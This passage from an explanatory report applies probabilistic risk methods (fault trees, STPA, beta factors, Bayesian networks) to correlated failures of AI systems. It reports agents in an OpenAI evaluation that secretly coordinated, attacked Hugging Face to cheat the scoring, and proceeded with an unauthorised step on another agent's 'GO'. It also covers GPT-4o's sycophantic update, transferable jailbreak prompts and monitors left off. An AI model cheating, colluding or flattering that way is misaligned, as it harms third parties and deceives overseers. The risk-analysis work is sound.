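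Anyone who put numbers into ASI-PATH would soon run into the problem of the two filters. To save space, the diagram uses one block of five failure types three times, once for each approach to making the AI's goals safe. One of the five is interference by an adversary, such as a rogue member of the development team. If the same person could sabotage every approach, the three copies of this failure are a single event and need a single name. The diagram doesn't show whether that is the case, so whoever writes the code has to decide.

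### Whether anyone can list the failures

Barrett and Baum took the structure of ASI-PATH from published work, so apart from some catch-all nodes it contains only failures that somebody had already described. That may be a serious limitation for general-purpose AI, for reasons that Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues give in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), although they defend the wider method. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of a power network's generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network has no such parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with each round of retraining. It may also find ways to satisfy its objective that its designers never considered.

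Even with a complete list of failures, gates may be too crude to connect them. Koessler and Schuett conclude that fault trees and event trees "on their own may be too simplistic" to give much insight into catastrophic AI risks, though they add that variations could be very useful. The trees reduce everything to yes-or-no events in one-way chains, whereas these risks also involve economic and political pressures that affect each other. Suppose one company releases a model early, its rival cuts testing to keep up, and the first company then hurries its next release. A fault tree can't represent this loop because an event in the tree can't be one of its own causes.

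Koessler and Schuett recommend *causal mapping* for such cases. A group writes down events relevant to a problem, clusters them, and draws arrows to show how they affect each other. The group then looks for loops and for events with many arrows. The method is quick and can handle loops, but in its usual form it doesn't provide probabilities, so it can't replace a fault tree for someone who needs them.

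They also encourage companies to try systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method that Chin suggests for non-linear pathways. STPA treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst draws the people and machines that issue commands, the processes they control and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons a controller might do any of these things.

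In the update example, one such command is "switch the agent off". The operators might give it too late because the agent has rerouted power around each local overload, so their screens look normal until there is no spare capacity left. An analyst who builds a fault tree by asking which component broke could easily miss this sequence, because the agent, the screens and the operators have all done what they should.

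STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes than older techniques. Koessler and Schuett report that this is still contested, and that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones. Because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, they advise companies to start with bow-ties, despite the same tendency to oversimplify, and to keep STPA for complex issues. It also seems possible to use STPA before drawing the fault tree. Once the analyst has found the late shutdown, they can add "the screens hide the lost capacity" to the tree as a basic event.

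Whether a fault tree is suitable also depends on what the analyst wants to model. Koessler and Schuett were writing for companies worried about catastrophes on the scale of millions of deaths, and they left out many traditional techniques for hardware reliability. They added that companies should reconsider these techniques if AI systems become part of critical infrastructure, as in the update example. The objection about loops is also weaker over short periods. Competition between AI companies could change the number of faulty updates over several years, but it will hardly affect whether operators can run the network by hand on a given night. A fault tree for one version of the agent over a few months is therefore much easier to defend than one for "AI" over a decade.

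### Searching for what is missing

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, so they propose sampling the possibilities systematically. Their framework divides an AI system and its surroundings into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of software vulnerabilities
- affordances, meaning the access and connections that let the system act
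- impact domains, where the harm would occur

Each category splits into narrower headings, down to individual hazards, and assessors have to add hazards specific to their system. At each heading, they imagine that one aspect of the system is as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider competence as well as incompetence, since a system can do damage by succeeding at the wrong thing. The distributors' agent could misread a sensor through incompetence, but it could also reroute power so efficiently that no spare capacity remains. A list of malfunctions would probably omit the second hazard, which comes from competence.

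This framework uses fault trees as one tool for reasoning backward from a harm, and event trees for reasoning forward. The probabilities are deliberately coarse. Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, most a factor of ten wide, and one of six severity bands, and a table converts the pair into a risk level. For each group of aspects, the final report shows the *highest* risk level of any scenario. Taking the maximum prevents mild scenarios from diluting a severe one, and assessors don't have to work out how the scenarios depend on each other. But ten separate routes to a catastrophe get the same score as one, so the score can't be used as the probability of the top event.

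The search is a sensible response to the criticism that analysts list only the failures they happen to think of, but how well it works is still unclear. The 2025 paper describes the tool as an early spreadsheet version in its first user tests. Expert reviewers liked the approach, but studies of how many hazards it finds had yet to be done. A careful search should leave fewer causes missing, but analysts can't tell from the search how many remain.

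For the remainder, an analyst can add a *leak* term, a basic event that means "some cause not in this tree". Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenario has the same purpose, and Barrett and Baum put catch-all nodes such as "other failure" at several levels of ASI-PATH. The leak usually goes through an OR gate directly below the top event. If it has probability ℓ and is independent of the modelled causes, which together have probability *p*, the top event has probability

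1 − (1 − ℓ)(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.018 for the two filters and a leak of 0.01, this comes to about 0.028.

Choosing ℓ is the hard part. Trials give some evidence, because an analyst can check whether every failure had a cause already in the tree. If 300 independent trials produce no failure from an unlisted cause, the analyst can rule out a leak above about 0.01 with 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Lowering that limit to 0.001 takes about 3,000 trials. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. A provider that retrains its model every month would have to restart the count each time, or argue that the old trials still apply.

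The result also depends on where the analyst places the leak. If each filter has its own independent leak of 0.01, the probability that a dangerous request gets through is about 0.020, compared with 0.028 when a single leak defeats both filters. To choose between the two, the analyst must judge whether the filters share unlisted causes of failure, which by definition nobody has examined. When two safeguards run on the same model, the single leak is the safer choice.

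## Why failures of AI systems coincide

An analyst needs to know how AI systems can fail together before choosing between one leak for both filters and a separate leak for each. The table lists six ways, with examples from the illustrative power network. The last column gives the effect of adding an agent from a second vendor, because most buyers would think of that remedy first.

| What the systems share | How they fail together | Would a second vendor help? |
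|---|---|---|
| A model or an update | A faulty update reaches every distributor overnight | Yes, unless both vendors build on the same model |
| A prompt weakness | Somebody publishes wording that works on every distributor's agent | Only if the wording fails on the second vendor's model |
| Training data and methods | Two rival agents misread the same unusual sensor pattern | Probably not much |
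| A cloud service | A data centre fails and both vendors' agents go offline | Only if the vendors use different data centres |
| A blind spot in the safeguards | The rollout team watches the same measures as the testers | Not unless somebody also changes the checks |
| An adversary | One group attacks every distributor on the same night | It makes the group's work harder, but the attacks still coincide |

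### What deployed systems share

A shared update is the easiest of these to recognise, because the provider sends the same file to every customer at nearly the same time. Members of a British consortium on AI in financial services put "contagion and disruption from model updates" among their five main areas of concern, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*. An AI system can cause losses without anyone attacking it, which the insurance economist Martin Eling treats as a difference from ordinary cyber risk, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. One failure can also hit several firms that depend on the same model.

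Every deployment can have the same prompt weakness for months without any damage. The deployments fail together only when somebody publishes the wording that exploits it, so publication is a *shared trigger*, a common cause that acts at a given moment. Without the trigger, a hundred deployments with the same weakness will probably fail on different days rather than in a single incident.

AI systems from different vendors can fail together because they run on the same cloud host, and a buyer who chose two vendors to be safe may never learn that they share one. El Español's *La IA o los desastres naturales multiplican los riesgos económicos* (2026) reports, from a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics, that three companies controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. If AI vendors choose their hosts independently and in proportion to market share,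 two vendors will have the same host at least 16% of the time, and among five vendors, at least two will share a host at least 81% of the time. These figures are minimums because they assume that the three companies are equally large and that the other 30% of the market consists of tiny hosts, which makes sharing as unlikely as possible. Vendors with the same host won't always go down together, since many outages affect only part of a provider's network.

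Adversaries make failures dependent by choosing when and where to attack. Suppose two independent filters each miss a tenth of dangerous requests, so that 1 request in 100 gets past both. An attacker who tries 300 unrelated requests has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it on every deployment with the same filters. The 1 in 100 figure is correct for a random request, but it is a very poor estimate of the probability that the fortieth deployment will fail after the first thirty-nine have failed.

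### Common cause or propagation

Failures can also coincide through propagation, where one failure causes another. Suppose a northern and a southern electricity distributor each have blackouts on 10 nights out of 1,000, with 8 of those nights in common. Faulty updates may have been the common cause of both blackouts on all 8 nights. Or the blackouts may have propagated, with each northern blackout overloading the lines between the two networks and bringing down the south.

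To tell a common cause from propagation, the analyst can ask whether the second failure would have happened without the first. If somebody had kept the northern network running each time and changed nothing else, the southern network would still have failed on all 10 nights under a common cause, but on only 2 under propagation.

The southern distributor's probability of a blackout, given one in the north, is 0.8 whether failures propagate from north to south or have a common cause. The counts therefore can't show which mechanism is at work, and the frequency of double blackouts is the same under both. The mechanism matters for prevention, because strengthening the northern network would prevent four fifths of the south's blackouts under propagation but none under a common cause.

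The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the order of events in the logs or data from a month when engineers had disconnected the two networks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask for separate explanations of an initiating failure and of its propagation, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. In a tree, a common cause is a single event under both failures, like the flaw behind the two filters, whereas propagation makes the probability of the second failure depend on whether the first has happened.

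Many real cases combine a common cause with a chain reaction. Suppose two banks use similar trading models that both sell on the same news. Their sales push the price down, which makes a third bank's model sell as well. The first two sales had a common cause, but the third bank would not have sold if the others hadn't. Jón Daníelsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, warns in Moneycab's *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken* that similar models reacting at machine speed could turn a manageable shock into a systemic one before anyone has time to respond.

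### Two faulty updates

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made its answers excessively agreeable. They flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The bad answers had a common cause in the update, since one user's answer didn't cause another's.

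OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update passed most of its checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch checks tested for it, and it hadn't explicitly asked the experts who tried the model by hand to look for it. Some of these experts still reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users seemed to like the model.

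One of these checks, the user trial, also appears to have shared a blind spot with the training. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's user trials rely partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to get approval will naturally do well in a trial that measures approval. OpenAI doesn't draw this connection explicitly, but it says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the trial lacked the right signals to catch the problem.

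The expert testers had a different blind spot, and they noticed that the model seemed strange, but this didn't stop the launch. The reason looks like propagation. OpenAI would presumably have held the update back if the user trial had gone badly, so the trial's misleading result helped to defeat the one check that had worked. The branch for expert testing needed the probability that OpenAI would stop a launch when the testers were uneasy and all the measurements looked good. An analyst who instead estimated how often expert testers notice a strange model could have put a reassuring figure on that branch.

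Testing the update's changes separately hadn't revealed the problem either. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. A fault tree would join these changes at an AND gate, although an engineer who examined any one of them would have had no reason to call it a fault.

The rollout started on a Thursday and finished the next day, but OpenAI wasn't sure something was wrong until Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. If a fault takes three days to recognise, a one-day rollout will finish before anyone can catch it, however carefully they watch.

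A comparable failure outside AI occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Each computer would have crashed even if the others had not. The disruption at airports, however, was partly due to propagation. Delta Air Lines kept cancelling flights for days, in part because its system for matching crews to flights couldn't catch up.

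CrowdStrike's checks also shared an assumption with the update they were checking. The update and the program that validated it were both designed for 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20, according to the company's root cause analysis that August. The mismatch did no harm in earlier tests because they accepted any value in the last position, so the software never had to read it. CrowdStrike sent this type of update to all customers at once, without a staged rollout that might have caught the fault.

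The crashes were obvious within minutes. If an agent ran a power network slightly wrong, the fault might take much longer to confirm, as in the GPT-4o case, and by then every distributor could be using the faulty version.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in all. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored,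 so that they could cheat.

Much of this had common causes. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model. All of them could access the same internal store of software packages, which they turned into a message board. Many also had tasks that couldn't be done. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

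The message boards seem to have had a common cause. Two days after OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July, an agent set up the one that most of the others came to use. It didn't know that some agents had started another about five hours before, so it would presumably have set up its own without theirs. Copies of the same model, facing the same kind of obstacle with the same tools, had found much the same way around it. OpenAI believes the habit began in training, where it had taught some agents to work together on shared tasks.

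The decision to attack spread mostly by messages. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Then one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another confirmed it on the board, and participation rose rapidly to over 90%. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, so most of them probably would not have attacked Hugging Face that day without the news. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the four patterns behind the incident. One agent stopped because it judged a step to be unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO".

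Some agents read the board and declined to join, so even in this case one agent's participation didn't make another's certain. How likely another agent was to join, given that one had, depends on which agents the analyst counts. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it. The share falls to about 58% of all agents that ever used the board, and to a few per cent at most of all agents that OpenAI started. METR's records cover only agents that used the board, so they can't show what the others would have done if they had seen the same messages.

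At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board also went silent at once, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down, which would be another common cause.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and names impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. These events weren't independent, so multiplying their individual probabilities would not give the probability of all three occurring together. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to keep looking for another way, a persistent agent looks for longer, and this search led agents to the message board. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common over training that contributed to the main model.

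Several safeguards were missing for the same reason: this was an internal evaluation. The agents ran without the standing instructions and safety classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products, and the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It also believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An event tree with a separate branch for each of these safeguards would have to make every branch conditional on the decision to run the evaluation without them. The technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, but the failures of those controls are still correlated if one decision can remove them all.

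METR's own investigation had a similar weakness. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied for most of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often took on the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out. Without AI help, the team could have examined only a much smaller share of the material in six days.

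### Different vendors, similar mistakes

All the agents in the Hugging Face incident came from one company, which makes the dependence easy to suspect. A study by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen distinguishes *concentration*, in which organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from the less obvious *correlation*, in which separate systems fail in similar ways because they rest on similar data, assumptions, architectures or decision logic. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni*, correlated failures may involve no single breakdown that reveals the connection. Insurers may see a pattern only in claims, complaints and lawsuits at unrelated organisations.

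An outage at a shared provider and similar mistakes by rival systems are both common causes, and statisticians would call both correlation, but they differ in timing. The outage hits everyone at once, while the mistakes can be scattered over a year. The mistakes add up to a single incident only if something puts the systems in the same situation at the same moment, such as a published prompt weakness or an unusual storm that confuses every distributor's agent.

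Zurich's study mainly warns that using several AI providers can give companies a false sense of security, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. The British consortium had also raised the possibility of correlated errors across vendors. But Zurich's study is based on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 with its executives and 14 with outside experts. Such interviews can show what insurers worry about, but they can't establish how often rival models fail together.

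In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

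The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the probability that one model is wrong given that another is. The following illustrative table shows how the two quantities combine when two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 100 wrong.

| Number of questions | Independent models | Dependent models |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 | 50 |
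| Both give the same wrong answer | about 3 | 30 |

When two independent models both get a question wrong and pick among the three wrong answers at random, they pick the same one a third of the time. If a company ran both models and called in a person whenever they disagreed, it would miss about 3 errors with the independent models and 30 with the dependent ones. The difference is ninefold because the dependent models are both wrong on the same question 5 times as often and, when they are, pick the same wrong answer 1.8 times as often.

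Goel, Strüber and colleagues built a measure that includes both effects for *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025):

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the given accuracies would agree by chance. Subtracting it prevents two highly accurate models from counting as similar merely because both are usually right. The dependent models in the table agree on 880 questions (850 right and 30 wrong), compared with about 813 expected by chance, so their similarity is 0.067/0.187, or about 0.36. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, not just their final choices.

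Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, which is a direct problem for companies that use one model to check another. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, so an estimate based on older models may understate the dependence between newer ones.

Part of the similarity may come from the questions. As models improve, their remaining errors will tend to be on the hardest questions or on those with a wrong official answer. When the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error.

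Attack prompts that work on one vendor's model can also work on another's, but their success rates vary widely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attack prompts on openly available models and then tried them on commercial ones. They reported success rates of up to 66% for Google's PaLM 2 and about 2% for Anthropic's Claude 2. The prompts did especially well against OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers suggested that this might be because Vicuna, one of the open models they used, was trained on ChatGPT's output. If so, shared training data produced a shared weakness. All these models are obsolete, so the rates are of little use today. But an analyst who needs a transfer rate should still measure it for the particular pair of models, because an average over such different pairs would be badly wrong for most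 of them.

### From agreement rates to rare failures

Agreement on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to whether rare, severe failures coincide. Suppose two rival agents share a flaw that makes both fail disastrously on 1 input in 10,000, and neither fails disastrously on any other input. A test of 1,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, and a single such input would hardly change the similarity score. Yet if the first agent fails disastrously on an input, the second is certain to do the same. Conversely, two models could miss all the same history questions and still have unrelated disastrous failures.

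Researchers also give every model the same questions, whereas deployed agents usually see different inputs. The distributors' agents might share a weakness but fail months apart because the sensor pattern that exposes it reaches them at different times. Analysts therefore need to combine a similarity score with an estimate of how often many deployments face the same situation at once. A nationwide storm could make that likely on the nights when a blackout would do the most harm.

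Most of these tests also score only single answers. An agent that runs a power network takes many steps, and an operator may correct an early mistake before it does damage. Two agents that give the same wrong answer on a test could therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on who is monitoring them.

The 60% is therefore a good reason to doubt that the agents fail independently, but it is a poor estimate of the probability for a branch such as "the second vendor's agent also fails". The distributors would learn more by running both vendors' agents through the same simulated storms and counting how often the second fails when the first does. If the first agent failed in 80 storms and the second failed in 60 of those, the estimated conditional probability would be 0.75, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.65 to 0.83. That interval accounts for chance, but not for kinds of storm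 missing from the simulations.

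## Putting shared causes into the model

Counting failures in simulated storms gives the analyst a conditional probability to use directly on a branch. Without such a trial, the analyst has to work out the dependence from what they know about its source. They may be able to name the shared cause, or the records may show only that copies of a safeguard tend to fail together. Sometimes the records show only a pattern of nights when many failures occurred, with no known explanation.

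### Naming the cause

Suppose the provider in the illustrative update example has never planted faults in trial updates, so the analyst has only the safeguards' marginal failure probabilities: 0.1 for the tests, 0.2 for the rollout and 0.05 for the manual fallback. But the provider's engineers know of one kind of fault that slowly corrupts the demand forecast without changing error rates or response times, so it can get past the testers and the rollout team and then mislead the operators. The analyst assumes that 5% of faulty updates carry a hidden fault like this, and that the three safeguards then fail with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5.

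The next step is to calculate the tree twice, once for hidden faults and once for ordinary ones, and to weight the results by 0.05 and 0.95. The figures for ordinary faults have to be lower than the marginal probabilities, which already include the hidden faults. For the tests, the ordinary figure is

(0.1 − 0.05 × 0.9) / 0.95 ≈ 0.058

and the other two follow in the same way.

| Illustrative probabilities | Hidden fault (5%) | Ordinary fault (95%) | All faulty updates |
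|---|---|---|---|
| Tests miss it | 0.9 | 0.058 | 0.1 |
| Rollout misses it | 0.9 | 0.163 | 0.2 |
| Fallback fails | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| **All three fail** | **0.405** | **0.00025** | **0.0205** |

With 2 faulty updates a year, the frequency of catastrophe is about 0.041 per year, or once in 24 years. Assuming independence would give only 0.002. Hidden faults make up a twentieth of the faulty updates but cause 99% of the catastrophes, so if the provider halved its tests' miss rate for ordinary faults, the total would fall by less than 1%. Halving the number of hidden faults would cut the total roughly in half.

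It is easy to forget to lower the ordinary figures. Here the mistake would barely change the total, to 0.042, but the tests in the model would miss 14% of faults, compared with 10% in the provider's records. The marginal probabilities also limit how common the hidden fault can be. If 12% of faulty updates carried it, the fallback would fail on at least 6% of all faults, which contradicts the recorded 5%.

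Multiplying the probabilities down a column is valid only if the named cause explains all the dependence between the safeguards. Suppose the provider later runs the trial of 1,000 planted faults and gets the counts given earlier, with 80 faults escaping both the tests and the rollout and 24 escaping all three safeguards. The analyst's table predicts about 49 and 20. The prediction for all three safeguards is close, but the testers and the rollout team evidently share another blind spot that the analyst hasn't named.

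Software can do this kind of calculation for large trees. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that its developers have used in projects with the European Space Agency and Boeing. The analyst defines a common cause and lists the faults it triggers, either all at once or one after another within set time limits. For example, debris from a burst engine might disable several parts of an aircraft. The tool treats all other faults as independent, so the calculation leaves out any shared cause the analyst doesn't name.

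Engineers can estimate the 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 by planting hidden faults on purpose. If they plant 100 and the tests miss 90, the 95% interval for the tests' miss rate runs from about 0.82 to 0.95. The 5% is much harder to estimate. Even if it is correct, 2 faulty updates a year would produce a hidden fault only about once a decade, with a 36% chance of none in ten years. The provider might also undercount hidden faults, since its engineers can't see them with the usual measures. The total depends heavily on this share. If the share were 1%, the total would be only about 0.010 per year.

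### When only the total is known: the beta factor

Often the records show that copies of a component fail together but don't show why. Reliability engineers then use the *beta factor* (β), the fraction of a component's failures that strike all its redundant copies at once. If each of *n* copies fails with probability *Q*, then

P(all *n* fail) ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

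Suppose a company puts three similar filters in front of an AI agent. Each misses 10% of dangerous requests, and β, the share of those misses that come from a cause common to all the filters, is 0.1. All numbers in this discussion of filters are illustrative. The probability that all three filters miss a request is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107. If they failed independently, it would be 0.001. Adding a fourth filter lowers the probability only to about 0.0101, and no number of filters can bring it below 0.01. Halving β would lower the probability for three filters to about 0.0059, so the company should spend its money on making the filters less alike.

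The two filters in the earlier fault tree, which shared a flaw in their underlying model, also had a β of about 0.1 (0.01 out of 0.0991). An analyst can use the beta factor without knowing about the flaw, but the factor doesn't identify what the engineers need to repair.

The beta factor is also an average over every cause in the records, so it is a poor guide to any particular failure. Suppose one of the three filters has failed. If somebody mistyped its settings, the other two are probably fine, but if a bad update went to the model that all three share, the others have almost certainly failed too. The β of 0.1 may be right on average, but it is wrong in both of these cases.

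### Events that disable some of the copies

The simple beta factor model cannot represent an event that disables two filters out of three. NUREG/CR-4780 and NUREG/CR-5485, reports from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describe two models that can. Suppose the company's records contain 100 failure events. One filter failed alone in 90 of them, two failed together in 6, and all three failed together in 4.

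The *alpha-factor model* uses the proportions of events directly, so α₁ = 0.90, α₂ = 0.06 and α₃ = 0.04. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause*, call it one of the most widely adopted models of common-cause failure. It is appealing because analysts can estimate its parameters by counting events.

The *multiple Greek letter model* uses the same records but counts individual filter failures instead of events. The 100 events contain 90 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 4 = 114 failures. Here β is defined more broadly, as the fraction of a filter's failures that it shares with at least one other filter, which is 24/114, or about 0.21. A second parameter, γ, is the fraction of those shared failures that involve at least two other filters, which is 12/24, or 0.5. Each additional filter in the group adds a parameter, so a group of four would need a third,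 δ.

The simple beta factor is about 0.105, because the events that struck all three filters account for 12 of the 114 individual failures. Those events make up only 4% of all events, so counting events instead of individual failures would give 0.04, which can be a serious error.

The extra parameters matter most when a system can fail while some of its copies still work. If the company blocks a request only when at least two of the three filters object, a dangerous request gets through whenever at least two miss it. If each filter still misses about 10% of requests, the probability of this is about 0.043 with double failures included and about 0.033 with the simple beta factor of 0.105.

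None of these models identifies causes, and some reliability engineers have tried to add them. O'Connor and Mosleh extended the alpha-factor model to do this. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) covers another approach that includes failure causes explicitly, with the aim of making nuclear risk models more accurate. With such methods, an analyst who knows that the filters have separate configuration files but run on the same AI model could, in principle, remove configuration errors from the common part and keep model flaws in it.

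For reactors, at least, common-cause failures can be estimated from records. The NRC has published such estimates for US nuclear plants, using the event reports that the plants file and a national database of equipment failures. Analysts still have to decide which components belong to the same group, and the usual guidance is to group those that are similar in features such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. In a later report, the NRC acknowledges that uncertainties in common-cause modelling can lead to overestimates. The report gives revised guidance on how to form groups and how to treat failures shared between reactor units, and recommends further research on both.

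An analyst of AI systems must also decide which ones to group as copies. Two hospitals' assistants may have the same underlying model and update schedule but do different work, and whether they count as copies will change β. Identical pumps wear out at different times, but two copies of a model give the same answer to the same request unless their answers include some randomness. Without that randomness, β for that request is 1. If the copies rarely see similar requests, they may hardly ever fail together. β therefore depends as much on how people use the copies as on the copies themselves, and an analyst can't apply a value measured under one pattern of use to another.

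### Bayesian networks

Tests, a staged rollout and a control-room crew aren't copies of one another, so the models for redundant components don't suit the update example. A Bayesian network can connect events of different kinds. The analyst draws a node for each event and an arrow from each direct cause, or *parent*, to its effect. A node with no parents gets a marginal probability. Every other node gets a table with a row for each combination of its parents' states. The probability of any complete set of outcomes is then

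P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × P(x₂ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents)

This is the chain rule with the irrelevant conditions removed. Each event's probability is conditional on its direct causes rather than on everything earlier in the path.

In the update example, "hidden fault" is the common parent of the three safeguard failures. The network needs one number for the hidden fault and two for each safeguard, and all seven are already in the table above. It gives the same total of 0.041 a year, but the analyst can now enter what has happened so far and recalculate everything else, including the probability of the hidden fault.

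| What the operators know (illustrative) | Probability of a hidden fault | Probability that the fallback fails |
|---|---|---|
| The update is faulty | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The tests missed the fault | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| The rollout missed it too | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The tests' failure is evidence of a fault that will weaken the operators, but it doesn't weaken them itself, so no arrow runs from the tests to the fallback.

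A common parent also saves work. Jackson and colleagues point out in their paper on the 2026 workshop that the number of pairwise correlations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Five parameters have 10 and ten have 45. With one common parent, each extra safeguard adds only two numbers. The workshop paper gives a good candidate for such a parent. A language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection, and a node for the model's general ability could account for both.

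### A network for risk thresholds

Several of the same researchers had already proposed Bayesian networks for AI risk. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) examined the points at which AI companies say a model's hacking ability would require extra precautions. They found that most companies use yes-or-no cut-offs and vague words such as "meaningful" or "significant". They suggest breaking each threshold into measurable variables, such as how easily criminals can get the model and how well defences work. The network's last node would give the probability that the risk has reached a given level, such as "high" or "intolerable".

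Their example is a network for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Its nodes include the AI's command of language and email filtering, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The diagram shows what such a network would look like but doesn't estimate the risk.

The phishing case also shows why the arrows matter. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked links in automated, AI-written phishing messages, compared with 12% for traditional ones. Heiding and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, detected 97.25% of phishing messages. If the two failures were independent, multiplying 54% by the 2.75% that it missed would mean that about 1.5% of messages both get through and succeed. But a message convincing enough to escape detection may also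 be more likely to fool the reader. If so, the true figure is higher than 1.5%, though it can't exceed 2.75%. A network could represent this by making the quality of the writing a parent of both failures.

The tables can become enormous because each parent multiplies the number of rows. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows. Jackson and colleagues give one phishing variable four states, and a node with five such parents would also need 1,024 rows, with several probabilities in each. No expert could fill in that table sensibly. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions.

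An analyst can shorten a table by assuming that each parent has a separate chance of causing the event. Reliability engineers call this a *noisy-OR*, and it reduces the 1,024 rows to ten numbers, plus perhaps one for unlisted causes. However, the assumption fails when two conditions are harmless separately but dangerous together, as the changes in OpenAI's sycophantic update may have been. In that case, the table would leave out part of the dependence that the analyst drew the arrows to represent.

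Like fault trees, standard Bayesian networks handle loops poorly, because no path of arrows can return to its starting point. Suppose the power agent shifts load onto a line, the line heats up, and the agent reacts by shifting load again. The analyst can break the loop by drawing separate nodes for 6:00, 6:05 and 6:10, so that each state affects only later ones. According to the workshop paper, this is feasible but adds many more parameters to estimate.

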